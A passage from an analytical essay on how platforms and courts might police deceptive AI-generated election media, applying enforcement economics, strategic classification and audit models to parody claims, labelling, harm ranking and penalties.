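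The last row of the table shows what happens if the platform accepts claims of parody and half the malicious posters the detector caught make one. Reviewers then open 12 clips to find a malicious one, up from 6.5, and 4,500 malicious clips go back online.

That row assumes that no innocent posters get their clips cleared the same way. If half of them did, the malicious share would return to 15%, and the platform would have cleared 24,750 innocent clips along with the 4,500 malicious ones. Claims of parody help a platform sort its queue only if honest posters make them more often than liars do. Honest posters probably would at first, because most liars wouldn't think of it, but the difference would shrink as more liars learned that the excuse worked.

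### Penalising the act or the harm

A rule can penalise someone for posting a prohibited clip or only for the damage the clip does. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement partly by the stage at which the law intervenes. Enforcement can prevent an act, penalise it whether or not it causes harm, or penalise only the harm that results.

Suppose a poster gains *b* from a clip, the chance of detection is *p* and the chance that the clip does harm is *q*. A poster who cares only about the average outcome will hold back if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

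- A penalty for the act applies with probability *p*, so it must be at least *b*/*p*.
- A penalty for harm applies only if the clip does harm and the enforcer catches the poster, so it must be at least *b*/(*pq*).

If a person gains $1,000 from posting a clip that has a 10% chance of being detected and a 5% chance of causing harm, the fine needed to deter them is $10,000 for the act or $200,000 for the harm. If 1,000 people post such clips, about 100 would be fined for the act or about five for the harm, and either rule would collect about $1 million. Garoupa and Obidzinski likewise find in *The Scope of Punishment* that the two approaches deter equally well in a simple model, but that penalties for acts fall on more people.

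A fine for the act and a fine for the harm stop deterring equally when offenders can't pay. Someone with $30,000 can pay the fine for the act, but would lose at most $30,000 to a $200,000 fine for the harm. With a 0.5% chance of having to pay, the expected fine is $150, far less than the $1,000 gain. Shavell (2003) gives a milder example in which an act yields a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 of harm. If the offender is certain to face the penalty, a penalty for the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50, while a penalty for the harm deters only people with at least 500.

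This matters for the narrower election laws that courts seem to prefer, such as the ban Judge Mendez suggested on lies that actually interfere with voting. With the figures above, punishing only lies that cause this harm would require a penalty 20 times larger. In practice the multiple would be even higher, because the state would have to show which voters stayed home because of the clip, and it seldom could.

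Shavell also gives reasons to wait for harm. When the state knows little about how dangerous an act is, the harm is good evidence. Waiting saves money, since most dangerous acts hurt nobody and never reach a court. So the state tends to regulate precautions that are clearly worthwhile and that inspectors can check, such as hotel sprinklers, and to leave careless habits, such as keeping oily rags in a cupboard, to lawsuits after a fire.

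A visible label is easy to require in advance, as fire codes require sprinklers, because anyone can check for it and it costs little. "Irresponsible satire" is harder to ban in advance, because an official can't tell which jokes will mislead people. But the argument for waiting until harm occurs is weaker for elections than for fires, because a burnt hotel is visible and a vote that somebody didn't cast usually isn't.

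Where offenders are anonymous or unable to pay, Shavell recommends prevention, such as fencing a reservoir when polluters would be hard to catch. An AI company takes the same approach when it refuses to clone a candidate's voice. The refusal also blocks people with good reasons to clone the voice, and it does little if another company will do it.

A fine can also be based on the harm done instead of the offender's gain. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the basic formula as the harm divided by the probability of detection, so $1,000 of harm with a 25% chance of detection calls for a $4,000 fine. This formula is hard to apply to the warning call because nobody can put a price on a lost vote. For the war video, the gain is easier to find. If two million views on X earn $24 and the chance of detection is one in ten, losing $240 would be enough to offset the gain.

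### What it costs to change the signal

Penalties can make cheating unprofitable, and so can judging people by something that is hard to fake. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads it and can then change what Jury sees, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2, the difference between the two outcomes.

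One of their examples is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can buy books and leave them unread. A spammer who sends a link to malware could get past a filter by removing the link, but the message would then no longer serve its purpose.

The parody excuse is even easier to arrange than the books. Realism, like the malware link, is harder to give up. The consultant could make the cloned voice sound robotic to satisfy a rule against lifelike clones, but the voters would then hang up. A prominent spoken notice at the start of the call would have much the same effect.

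Hardt and colleagues also show that Jury can plan for this behaviour. For a broad class of cost functions, they can efficiently learn a rule that performs almost as well as possible once people have reacted to it. On review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimated costs were somewhat wrong. But for cost functions in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. The model also assumes that Contestant acts alone, while a propagandist can have an accomplice strip the label.

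An enforcer can still use a signal that is easy to fake by checking some of the claims. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such audits to the game. Faking stops when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is at least the gain from faking.

In their example, a rejected applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent some assets at a cost of 0.2, and being caught costs 2. If the lender detects 5% of invented assets, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%.

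A platform could treat parody claims the same way. It would check a published share of them, looking at whether the account regularly posts jokes and whether the original had a label. It would penalise a false claim more heavily than an unlabelled clip, so a claim would be some evidence that the clip was parody.

Every audit can wrongly accuse an honest person, so more checking is not always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that society does best with just enough auditing to deter cheating. They also find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks. Platforms are in the firm's position, because when they mistakenly close a comedian's account, the comedian bears most of the loss.

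### Putting the tests in order

A common way to combine the tests is to screen clips by disclosure, use likely harm to decide which to deal with first, and use intent to set the penalty.

Disclosure is a sensible first test because it doesn't require knowing what the poster was thinking, and all five invented clips fail it. But it works only if someone can tell that an unlabelled clip is synthetic, and audits have found that platforms miss many fakes even when the maker of the AI tool has marked them. The Oversight Board called Meta's methods for labelling video "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for a crisis.

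Labelling AI-generated media also shouldn't rule out liability for the harm it causes, for example when someone posts a deepfake that degrades a colleague. Shavell points out that obeying safety regulations is not a general defence in a lawsuit, so a restaurant with sprinklers can still be liable for a fire.

Harm is easier to use for ranking cases than for prohibiting them. Judge Mendez objected that nobody can predict whether a clip will lose a candidate votes, but a moderator can tell without that prediction that the warning call is more urgent than the crowd ad, because the call tells people to do something irreversible the next day. The councillor joke can probably wait a few hours, though not weeks, and the crowd ad could wait until somebody complains.

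Ranking also makes the base-rate problem more manageable. If it put half of the 9,000 malicious clips in the first tenth of the queue, 4,500 of the first 5,850 clips reviewers opened, or 77%, would be malicious. That assumption is optimistic, and the ranking would have to use facts available at posting, such as the date of the vote or the account's record. Meta's fact-checking queue instead ranks by popularity.

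Likely harm can also determine the remedy, as when the Oversight Board wanted the altered Duterte protest video labelled but not removed. A platform that can only remove a clip or leave it up has to be much surer of its prediction of harm.

Considering intent last gives the enforcer time to find evidence of it. A platform can act within hours to stop the recording of the warning call from spreading, and a court can read the consultant's messages months later. British law on sharing intimate images already treats motive this way, as a reason for a heavier sentence. Heavier penalties for deliberate deception also make sense in Shavell's terms, because people who plan to deceive usually try harder to hide. If that halves the chance of detection from 10% to 5%, the penalty needed for the $1,000 clip doubles to $20,000.

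The order matters because of the parody excuse. If the platform considers the excuse at the screening stage, a liar can use it to keep a clip online, as in the million-clip example. If it considers the excuse only when setting the penalty, the poster may avoid a ban, but the clip still comes down. This hurts real satirists, since a sketch about tomorrow's debate has little value if it is restored next week. A quick appeal for accounts with a record of labelled comedy would reduce the harm, though it would favour established comedians over new ones.

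Each layer also misses some of the malicious clips it should pass on. Three stages that each pass on 90% of the malicious clips they receive would together catch only about 73%, even if nobody tried to evade them. People who do try will target the weakest stage, for example by labelling a clip so that it never reaches the harm review, then having a friend post an unlabelled copy. To find out how often malicious clips get through, an enforcer has to review a random sample of the clips that were cleared, because complaints reveal only the mistakes that somebody has noticed.
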